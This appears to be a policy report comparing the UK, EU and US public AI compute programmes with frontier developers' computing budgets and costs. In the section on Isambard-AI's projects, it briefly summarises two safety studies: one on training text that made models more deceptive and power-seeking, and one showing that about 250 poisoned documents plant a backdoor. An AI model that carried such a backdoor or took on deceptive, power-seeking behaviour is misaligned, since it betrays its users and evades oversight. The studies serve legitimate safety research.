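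Demand has far exceeded what the machines can supply. In its first three months the unit received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that many if it did nothing else. The unit responded by doubling the computing time available to its start-ups, but any extra hours on the existing machines must be taken from other uses.

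The unit also deals with frontier developers. The roadmap lists partnerships with Anthropic and with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, as ways for the UK to gain a "stake" in frontier AI. The unit that allocates public computing therefore has an interest in keeping at least one frontier developer willing to invest in Britain.

### What the hours have gone to

Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and about a quarter to companies, most of them small or medium-sized. The machine runs at more than 90% of capacity.

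London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated AIRR's early operation for the government and found that 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to innovations, new products or new services. Salmon, who summarises the findings, also mentions a companion study estimating that the wider public investment in AI computing returns £6 for every £1 spent. The survey respondents had received free computing time and would like more, so their answers are weak evidence of what it achieved. The survey is more useful as evidence that the government mainly wants to know whether AIRR produces discoveries and economic growth.

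London Economics judged that there had been enough capacity for the early users, but that demand was nearing the limit as start-ups arrived. The university says every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could grant. Both can be true if London Economics looked mainly at the months before the Sovereign AI awards.

National machines meet only a small part of the country's computing needs, but it is hard to say how small. Salmon describes another study for the government, by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates that the UK needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and that national programmes meet about 15% of this demand. These figures are inconsistent, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year. Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national facilities,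 so the 15% is likely to be much too high for the country as a whole.

A year after the launch, Isambard-AI had supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten of them, and gives the computing time for some:

| Project | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Models that diagnose dementia from blood samples (Prima Mente) | 1 million |
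| Language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish (University College London) | More than 500,000 |
| Recognising human actions in first-person video (University of Bristol) | 180,000 |
| Financial forecasting models (Manchester and University College London) | 50,000 |
| Mapping air pollution across the UK (University of Manchester) | About 400 |

The last figure is two days on eight chips, so a modest project can do a lot by retraining an existing model. The Prima Mente entry is hard to reconcile with the university's description of the company's newest model, which it says has 100 billion weights and was trained on 80 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that training would take 4.8 × 10^25 operations, about 40 times what a million GPU-hours would deliver at the speed Apertus reached. The model may use only a small part of its weights for each token, as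 many recent models do. Otherwise, either the company used far more than a million GPU-hours or one of the published figures is wrong.

Two of the ten projects are AI safety research. In one, the nonprofit Geodesic Research worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI makes the model misbehave. The team trained language models from scratch and added invented news, articles and fiction about AI to the training text. Text about deceptive, power-hungry AI made the models more inclined to deceive and seek power, while text about well-behaved AI made them less so. The positive examples had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the data.

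The other project measured how much harmful text an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. The institute, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Researchers had generally assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

Both studies needed a machine that let researchers train models themselves and control everything that went into them, and a public supercomputer is well suited to that. Neither study tested a frontier developer's finished model, and a frontier developer was a partner in the backdoor study. The university picked the ten stories itself, as NSF did with its five, so they are little evidence of the share of computing hours that goes to safety.

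### Safety in the open calls

None of the open routes in the table above prioritises AI safety or model evaluation. The AI for Science and Open Access calls both favour materials, fusion energy, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology, and the use of AI to make discoveries. The June 2025 launch call was for fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security.

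The Gateway route comes closest to supporting independent oversight of AI. UKRI's suggested topics for it include algorithms that withstand deliberate attacks, explain their decisions or correct for bias. These topics are about building better systems, but a project that tests existing models for such qualities could reasonably claim to fit. UKRI's Innovator call, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, left the subject open and asked for new algorithms, AI-assisted ways of working, data and early products.

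As a customer, the government has shown more interest in safety. One of the first four challenges in Sovereign AI's £180 million purchasing scheme is for companies to propose ways to manage the risks of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The winners get a contract, and the purpose is to help organisations adopt agents sooner.

The government relies on the AI Security Institute to test models and guarantees it computing time outside the open calls. A university group or charity that wanted to examine models without the institute would do best to start with Gateway, where 10,000 chip-hours would keep one four-chip node busy for the full three months. A much larger project would have to compete for computing time as scientific research.

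## The EU AI Factories and planned AI Gigafactories

The EU buys supercomputers jointly with national governments, and the partners divide the computing time according to what each has paid. The AI Factories add services for AI developers to these machines. The EU also plans to buy time on much larger sites, the AI Gigafactories, which companies will build and run.

### EuroHPC and the 2024 change to its law

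The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body founded in 2018 and based in Luxembourg, handles procurement. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 countries (some outside the EU) and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows it to receive up to €4.1 billion from EU programmes and requires the participating countries to contribute at least as much. Just over half of the EU's contribution comes from the Digital Europe Programme and most of the rest from Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

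EuroHPC bought its first machines mainly for research. The access principles in EuroHPC JU (2021) put public research and innovation first, although companies could also apply. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised European AI start-ups time on the supercomputers to train trustworthy models. The Commission issued its *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) in January 2024, and the Council adopted the amendment in June.

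The amended law lets EuroHPC buy and run supercomputers dedicated to AI and build services around them. EuroHPC JU (2024) lists the intended users as start-ups, smaller firms, industry, academia and the public sector. Start-ups, listed first, also appear in the law's official title.

An AI Factory combines a supercomputer with services that small AI companies usually lack. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists data facilities, programming help, training and cloud computing, along with a single office that directs users to all of them. Each factory also concentrates on particular industries. The Lithuanian one favours cybersecurity, green energy, smart industry and digital health (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

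Countries without a factory can set up an antenna, a national office linked to a factory elsewhere. The antenna's users access the factory's supercomputer remotely. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research funding, notes that an antenna may also buy a small number of chips for adjusting and testing AI applications.

### Nineteen factories and who pays for them

EuroHPC chose the first seven factories in December 2024. It had 13 by June 2025 and reached 19 that October, when it also selected the 13 antennas. The factories are in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland.

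The factories and antennas together account for €2.6 billion of investment. The EU put about €55 million into the antennas and national governments matched it, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025). That leaves about €2.5 billion for the factories, or roughly €130 million each. This is much less than the £225 million the UK spent on Isambard-AI, although three of the factories use supercomputers that EuroHPC had already ordered.

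EuroHPC also quotes a figure of about €10 billion for all spending on supercomputers and AI Factories from 2021 to 2027. The public money planned for the gigafactories, up to €10 billion, is separate.

The EU pays about half of the cost of most machines. European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU* gives a half share for the first seven factories. EuroHPC's figures for its supercomputer purchases are similar:

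| Type of machine | Purchase cost | EU contribution | EU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller and pre-exascale systems | €510 million | €240 million | 47% |
| Exascale systems | €568 million | €284 million | 50% |
| Mid-range systems and upgrades | €153 million | €54 million | 35% |

The EU gets computing time in proportion to its funding, so EuroHPC allocates between a third and a half of each machine's hours. The countries that paid the rest decide how to use their hours. A national body that tests AI models could therefore ask its own government for hours without applying to EuroHPC.

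### JUPITER and the other machines

In January 2026, EuroHPC's eight working supercomputers had 30,324 GPUs. Many were older than the H100, including Nvidia A100s and AMD MI250Xs. Three new machines (JUPITER in Germany, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden) were due to add 27,104 GH200s, the chip used in Isambard-AI.

JUPITER has most of these chips. Nvidia advertises 90 exaFLOPs for it, which implies about 22,700 chips at the chip's official rating, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI has. At the speed the Apertus team reached on the same chip, all of JUPITER would need about 16 days to perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold. Few if any users will ever get the whole machine for that long.

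EuroHPC expects the largest factories to have around 25,000 advanced chips each. Fifteen new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade are supposed to multiply Europe's AI computing capacity by five.

Most of the new machines were still only planned at the start of 2026. Three factories were to use JUPITER, Daedalus and a French exascale machine called Alice Recoque. Six were offering older supercomputers while they waited for new ones, and the other ten had no machine of their own to offer. Purchases have moved slowly since then, according to EuroHPC JU's list of board decisions, *Documents*. The board approved the winning bid for Finland's new machine in August 2026 and did not invite bids for one of the two Polish machines until November, two years after it chose the first factories.

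### Who can apply, and for how many hours

Users apply to EuroHPC for free computing time from the EU's share. Three application routes are for industry and one is mainly for researchers.

| Route | Who it serves | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and beginners | Small amounts | 1 to 3 months | Within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | Within 4 working days |
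| Large Scale | Companies with large models or applications | More than 50,000 | Up to 1 year | Expert panel, two rounds a month |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | Fixed amount for each machine | 6 months | Expert review, a round about every two months |

The rules for small projects are unusually light. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) requires only that the applicant be eligible and the project technically feasible, with no competition between applicants. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers 50,000 hours on almost the same terms. That is five times the limit on the UK's Gateway route, and enough for three training runs the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the study on filtering dangerous training text. Only the Large Scale route, listed in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories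 Access Calls*, involves real competition.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) limits industrial innovation to 30% of the EU's share of computing time and AI in science to 25%. Neither group is guaranteed any hours. JUPITER could supply at most about 200 million GPU-hours a year, half of which belong to the EU. AI in science could therefore receive up to 25 million, about four times what the main run for the larger Apertus model used. The remaining 45% or more of the EU's share is for EuroHPC's older access routes, which mostly serve scientific simulations, and for exceptions that the board approves.

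Priority rules let some applicants pass without further evaluation. On the industrial route, these are winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds promising start-ups. On the science route, they are EU-funded research projects. The rules do not mention model testers or regulators.

Public authorities can apply through the science route. EuroHPC JU lists them as eligible in its FAQ, and its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) includes "users from public sector". For the older machines, applicants can also come from some countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine.

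The science route would be an awkward fit for a government evaluator. The call is for research that uses AI models as part of its method, and reviewers score the work's excellence, innovation and impact and the team's plan for carrying it out. Checking whether a new model helps people make weapons is useful but not innovative. An evaluator that narrowly missed a deadline would wait about two months for the next one and up to another month for access, which is too slow if a developer allows only a few weeks for testing before release. EuroHPC also expects users to credit it in publications, take part in publicity events and submit a final report, which could conflict with keeping test questions secret, as NAIRR's publication rules do.

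A small private testing company that could describe its work as innovation could use the Fast Lane and get a decision within a week. Under the present rules, public bodies cannot use the industrial routes, so a start-up that sells safety tests can get EuroHPC hours faster than a government that wants to run them.

The 2021 principles also let the board grant a small part of the EU's computing time without a competition, either in an emergency or to a "strategic European initiative". In October 2026 the board used this rule to grant time in 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth, an EU project to simulate the planet's climate and weather. The board could use the same rule to reserve a share for a public evaluator if it agreed that testing AI models was strategic for Europe.

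### What the hours have gone to

Between December 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. It did not break down this total by universities, companies and public bodies, so readers cannot tell from it how much went to start-ups or to safety work.

The total is also a poor measure of AI computing. A node-hour is one hour on a whole server, whether it has four GPUs or none, and two-thirds of the servers in EuroHPC's working machines have no GPUs.

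The access policy limits industrial innovation to 30% of the EU's computing time, so most of that time probably goes to research of some kind. EuroHPC treats Destination Earth and the training of European language models as strategic uses, but not model testing.

### What EuroHPC means by "trustworthiness and compliance"

In April 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for a three-year project to coordinate the factories and antennas. One of the project's announced aims was to "promote trustworthiness and compliance" (EuroHPC JU, 2026). On its own, the phrase could mean that the factories would check AI models on the public's behalf.

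*Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas*, the entry in the Commission's CORDIS research database that gives the detailed terms, however, puts compliance under Data Labs, the parts of the factories that help developers find and prepare data. The labs are to remove or disguise personal details in datasets, provide secure places to process them, and advise on using data lawfully. These services help firms, mostly with data protection. The terms refer to EU legislation in general and do not mention the AI Act by name.

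The EU will pay up to €12.5 million, according to EU Funding Assistance's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas*. Of this, €7.5 million is for the Data Labs, €2.5 million is for general coordination, and €2.5 million is for a shared collection of web data for training. The page also mentions the "collective compliance" of the network, which seems to mean that the factories themselves will follow common rules.

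EuroHPC JU's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas* (2026) uses "trustworthy" to describe the AI that users build, and expects the project to help start-ups and other organisations develop it. The terms also cover testing, which developers do on their own models with data from the labs. This has been the idea from the start. In 2024 the Commission promised factory users support with testing, evaluating and validating large models, as ITPro's *The EU just launched a bold new initiative* reported.

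The skills involved are still useful for oversight. Factory staff who help a hundred firms test their models will know how to run tests at scale, and a public evaluator could hire them or ask for their help, although the call does not fund either arrangement.

### The gigafactory tender

The factories are too small to develop the most capable models. According to the 2026 regulation, even the most advanced of them will be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many chips. The regulation gave EuroHPC the power to support gigafactories on that scale.

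The European think tank interface counted 76 expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory when the plan was for five sites. By the time EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) appeared on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to as many as seven sites. The minimum size had fallen by then. In March, EuroHPC's slides described a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced chips, but by June the threshold was 75,000 H100-equivalents, which a site could reach with considerably fewer of the newest chips.

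The tender has two lots, for medium and large sites, and each site grows in two phases. The chip counts in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), slides that were not legally binding. CDE Almería, an EU information centre in Spain, reproduces the launch announcement, which gives the same amounts of money but gives sizes as multiples of Europe's largest AI Factory.

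| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size at first, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at first | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per site for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must match the EU's money. The advertised €10 billion of public funding consists of €1 billion for each of four medium sites and €2 billion for each of three large ones. Only about €2 billion of that is for the first phase, and EuroHPC says the EU's half of it is secure. The other €8 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed.

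EuroHPC expects the public money to attract more than €20 billion from private investors. That would bring the total to about €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion a site.

A first site of 25,000 H100-equivalents would be about the size of JUPITER. Until the expansion money arrives, a medium gigafactory would therefore be similar to one of Europe's largest AI Factories, but privately owned.

Bids for the AI Gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of 3 December 2026 for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites because some governments still had to finish their national budgets and commit money. It also told bidders to resubmit everything through new links because a technical problem had made the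 drafts and bids already in the system unusable.

EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027. Each winner has up to 18 months after signing its contract to start operating, and up to 12 more months to expand once the second phase begins. The medium sites are therefore unlikely to open much before the second half of 2028, and none of this capacity will help test the models of 2026 or 2027.

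### What the public money buys

Public bodies own the supercomputers at the AI Factories, while a consortium of companies and investors owns each gigafactory. The EU and national governments are the consortium's first big customers. They commit to buying computing time, which makes it easier for the consortium to borrow and raise the rest of the money.

The 2026 regulation allows the EU either to contribute up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. In answers published before the tender, EuroHPC JU explained that the EU would pay the contribution upfront and pay for computing time over about five years. The tender itself refers to buying computing time. Under either option, the EU gets computing time in proportion to its money, and the host country normally pays and receives at least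 as much.

At full size, seven gigafactories would hold at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. The EU's 17% share would be about 102,000, close to the roughly 106,000 that the UK has promised for 2030. The host countries would together have a similar amount, and the companies would control the remaining two-thirds. The EU and host-country figures are upper limits, because the public share falls if the sites cost more than expected or the second-phase money doesn't arrive.

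The consortium can sell its own part to almost anyone in Europe or a friendly country. According to the June slides, large international cloud companies may sign up as major customers and keep control over how they run their part of the site. Some of those companies also supply frontier developers with computing, so an evaluator could test a model on a site that depends on income from the developer's cloud partner. The regulation requires extra safeguards against conflicts of interest when chip suppliers join a consortium, but has no similar rule for customers.

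Under American export policy, contractors that buy chips from US companies must also comply with any restrictions the US government places on their use. European ownership of the site would not remove this dependence on US policy.

Governments keep some control through a public body at each gigafactory, with one representative from the Commission and one from each country that pays. This body must approve any change of ownership, any major change in the site's purpose, and any access deal with a foreign organisation that might threaten EU interests. The consortium manages everything else.

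The regulation is clearer about who can use the EU's hours. These hours must be free for bodies governed by public law, for smaller and fast-growing firms doing their own innovation, and for industrial research funded by EU programmes. The board must also reserve computing for EU-funded research projects and give them priority. Projects to build openly available frontier models can win free computing time in an EU-wide competition. Countries decide how to use their own share, and according to the June slides, governments can resell hours as well as hand them out.

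Public testers of AI models would qualify for free hours as bodies governed by public law, but the regulation does not reserve any for them. The one possible route to a reserved share is through the special rules that the board must write for projects that are "strategic for the Union" and for those related to security. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could ask for a share under either heading. The board would have to agree, and the Commission has a seat on it.

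## How the three programmes compare with frontier developers' budgets

At full size, the seven planned gigafactories would give the EU and the host countries a combined total of up to about 204,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. OpenAI alone was using about eight and a half times that at the end of 2025, years before the first gigafactory could reach full size. Governments' existing machines are much smaller than the planned ones.

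### How much computing the companies use

Frontier developers do not publish a count of their chips, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's estimates cover everything a company uses for research, training and serving customers, whether it owns the chips or rents them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval |
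|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were operating worldwide at that time, so other organisations had most of the world's AI computing.

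The OpenAI figure has the best evidence because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses that capacity to estimate how many chips OpenAI has. An H100, with its share of the server and network equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's next-generation GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a fleet with more of the new chips does more computing on the same electricity. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling roughly three months earlier, to allow for installation.

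Epoch then checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending. Press reports put the 2025 bill at $16.3 billion, which at the rental prices of the time implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. The two methods' estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. Epoch also sees a 10% chance that the power figures include cooling and other building loads, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips.

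The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a rival look small. The memo put Anthropic's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts, which Epoch widens to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that about half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than the rest of the fleet. This gives an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.19 million across 1,377 megawatts.

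Anthropic's figure could also be lower. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, yet the memo implies that it had around three-quarters of OpenAI's power. This may be because its fleet grew late in the year or its chips are cheaper. But if spending were the better guide, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch's interval. Evidence against this lower figure is Epoch's estimate that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 at the end of 2025, since Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere.

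The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how much of the parent company's large computing capacity goes to its AI laboratory. Neither parent company publishes this share, and Epoch acknowledges that its estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

### What the companies spend

Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, or about $108 million a day. In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million on both.

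Those costs took 58% of the quarter's revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of the money went on computing that Anthropic rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's share-sale filing. According to the filing, this part came to $5.0 billion, and such computing costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. A government that planned ahead would therefore get more hours of computing for the same money.

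Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over as long as 20 years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to Epoch AI, it agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Colossus 1 alone has nearly three times the computing capacity the UK has promised for AIRR in 2030.

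OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 bill.

Serving customers accounts for a large part of this. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research, which left around 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development by the end of the year.

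### The final run and the research behind it

The quoted cost of training a model usually covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers also use chips to try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that nobody outside the company sees.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs with total research compute spending at three companies. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind its released models, such as GPT-4.5, cost around a tenth of that. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final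 runs from the size of the models each company released, and allowed for a lag of one quarter between spending and release.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

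The shares measure money. The final runs would make up a larger share of total operations, because chips sit idle more often in research projects than in final runs. Even so, all three companies spent most of their research budgets on something other than the released models, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

A company or government that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked. MiniMax may be an example, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. Z.ai also trails the leaders, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. The public Apertus project looks more like MiniMax, since logged training took about 22% of the GPU-hours allocated to its 1.5 version.

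### The price of 10^26 operations

Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run with a short formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, the figure for the H100. The chips in Isambard-AI and JUPITER have about the same peak speed.

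A run of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold, would take about 112 million GPU-hours and cost about $225 million at $2 an hour. This assumes 25% utilisation, at which one chip does 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour.

At its maximum of about 48 million GPU-hours a year, Isambard-AI would need more than two years for this one run, and JUPITER would need about seven months. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of between 15% and 35%, which changes the answer a good deal:

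| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | All of Isambard-AI | All of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $374 million | 3.9 years | 344 days |
| 25% | 112 million | $225 million | 2.4 years | 206 days |
| 35% | 80 million | $160 million | 1.7 years | 147 days |

Apertus reached 32% on the same type of chip, so a competent public team could hope for the lower half of the table.

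The price is also uncertain. Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and combining the extremes of price and hours gives a cost of between $120 million and $560 million. Some developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the 112 million hours to about 73 million, because Denain and Wu use a peak about 50% higher for that format.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, increases the GPU-hours needed. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The chips spend most of their time generating the attempts, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a fifth of the operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ordinary training at 25%, the run would take about 146 million GPU-hours,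 30% more than in the worked example.

However, nobody gets an entire public machine for months. A research team that received the maximum EuroHPC allows for AI in science on JUPITER, about 25 million GPU-hours a year, would need four and a half years.

If all 1.74 million H100-equivalents in OpenAI's end-2025 fleet worked on a single run, they could do the same work, 112 million GPU-hours, in about 64 hours. In practice, the chips are in many places and about half of them serve customers.

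### Smaller runs than outsiders expected

A recent disclosure makes the public machines look more capable than these comparisons suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

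The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also quotes Anthropic's remark that in many cases the models "used considerably less". A run of 3 × 10^25 operations would take all of JUPITER about two months at 25% utilisation. This suggests that JUPITER, the largest European machine, already has enough chips for the final run of a model near the frontier.

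Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, argues that they probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, and works through a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26. His figures are an outsider's guesses. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take JUPITER about 20 months and Isambard-AI about seven years.

The disclosure also gives little information about the cost of the research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the modest training totals to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from each operation. Companies find those methods through experiments, which use chips. Anthropic's final runs may have been smaller than outsiders thought, but its total compute bill roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

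The shares in Denain and Wu's study give a rough idea of what a government would pay for the research as well as the final run. If the final run is 9.6% of the total, as at OpenAI, a run of 10^26 operations implies about 1.2 billion GPU-hours in all. At $2 an hour that costs $2.3 billion, nearly as much as the whole six-year NAIRR plan that Congress never funded. JUPITER would need almost six years to supply those hours, and Isambard-AI more than 24. At MiniMax's 22.6%, the cost falls to about $1 billion, but JUPITER would still need two and a half years. These shares describe a year's worth of released models, so applying them to one run gives only the order of magnitude.

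A rich country could therefore pay for one run of this size, and the EU already has a machine that could do it if all its other users gave up their time. But no public compute programme operating in 2026 has enough computing time for the experiments that made the run worth doing, and none of the three aims to support them.

The UK's promised 106,000 H100-equivalents could complete the example run in about six weeks and the whole research programme, at OpenAI's ratio, in about 15 months. But the promise is for 2030, and OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expects roughly the same growth in 2026, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The UK's target would equal 1.5% of that.

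### The programmes beside the companies

The tables use round exchange rates of $1.35 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro, and Anthropic's spending is taken as $108 million a day throughout. The comparison is imperfect because a government can use a machine it buys for about five years, whereas Anthropic's spending is mostly rent. Owning a busy machine can also be cheaper than renting one. If Isambard-AI runs for five years, its £225 million purchase price comes to about $1.30 per available GPU-hour, before most of the running costs.

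The NSF office that oversees NAIRR spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal 2025, which equals 2.3 days of Anthropic's spending. The UK expects AIRR to cost more than £300 million in 2029, or nearly four days of Anthropic's spending. EuroHPC's €10 billion for supercomputers and AI Factories, spread evenly over 2021 to 2027, equals about 15 days of that spending a year.

The tables below show total rather than yearly costs. The shares of OpenAI's fleet use Epoch's median estimate of 1.74 million. Every share would be about 40% larger at the low end of Epoch's interval and about 20% smaller at the high end.

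Machines in use or coming into service in 2026:

| Programme | Chips | Share of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet | Total cost | Days of Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, US (five university-run systems) | 1,360 of the H100 generation | 0.08% | No total published; the operations centre costs $35 million over five years | 0.3 for the operations centre |
| AIRR, UK: Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.3% | £225 million | 2.8 |
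| AIRR, UK: Zenith | Not published | Unknown | £36 million | Under 0.5 |
| EuroHPC: JUPITER | About 22,700 | 1.3% | Up to €568 million, the figure for all of EuroHPC's exascale systems | Up to 6 |

JUPITER, Isambard-AI and the American systems together equal 1.7% of OpenAI's fleet. EuroHPC also has about 30,000 other GPUs in its older machines, and two more machines are on the way. Counting all 57,428 of its GPUs as full H100s, which overstates their capacity, puts EuroHPC at 3.3% of OpenAI's fleet.

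Capacity that governments have announced or proposed:

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet | Total cost | Days of Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR as planned in 2023 (not funded) | Not specified | Unknown | $2.6 billion over six years | 24 |
| AIRR by 2030 | About 106,000 | 6% | More than £1 billion | More than 12 |
| EU AI Factories | No total published | Unknown | About €2.5 billion | 27 |
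| EU gigafactories at full size, public share only | Up to about 204,000 | 12% | Up to €10 billion, of which €2 billion is for the first phase | Up to 106, of which 21 for the first phase |

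## How much computing an evaluation needs

Testing a frontier model takes thousands of times less computing than training one, so public bodies can support far more testing than training. The computing a tester needs depends first on where the model runs.

| Kind of evaluation | Where the model runs | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a closed model | Servers of the developer or its cloud partner | Paid or free usage, and permission to test sensitive subjects |
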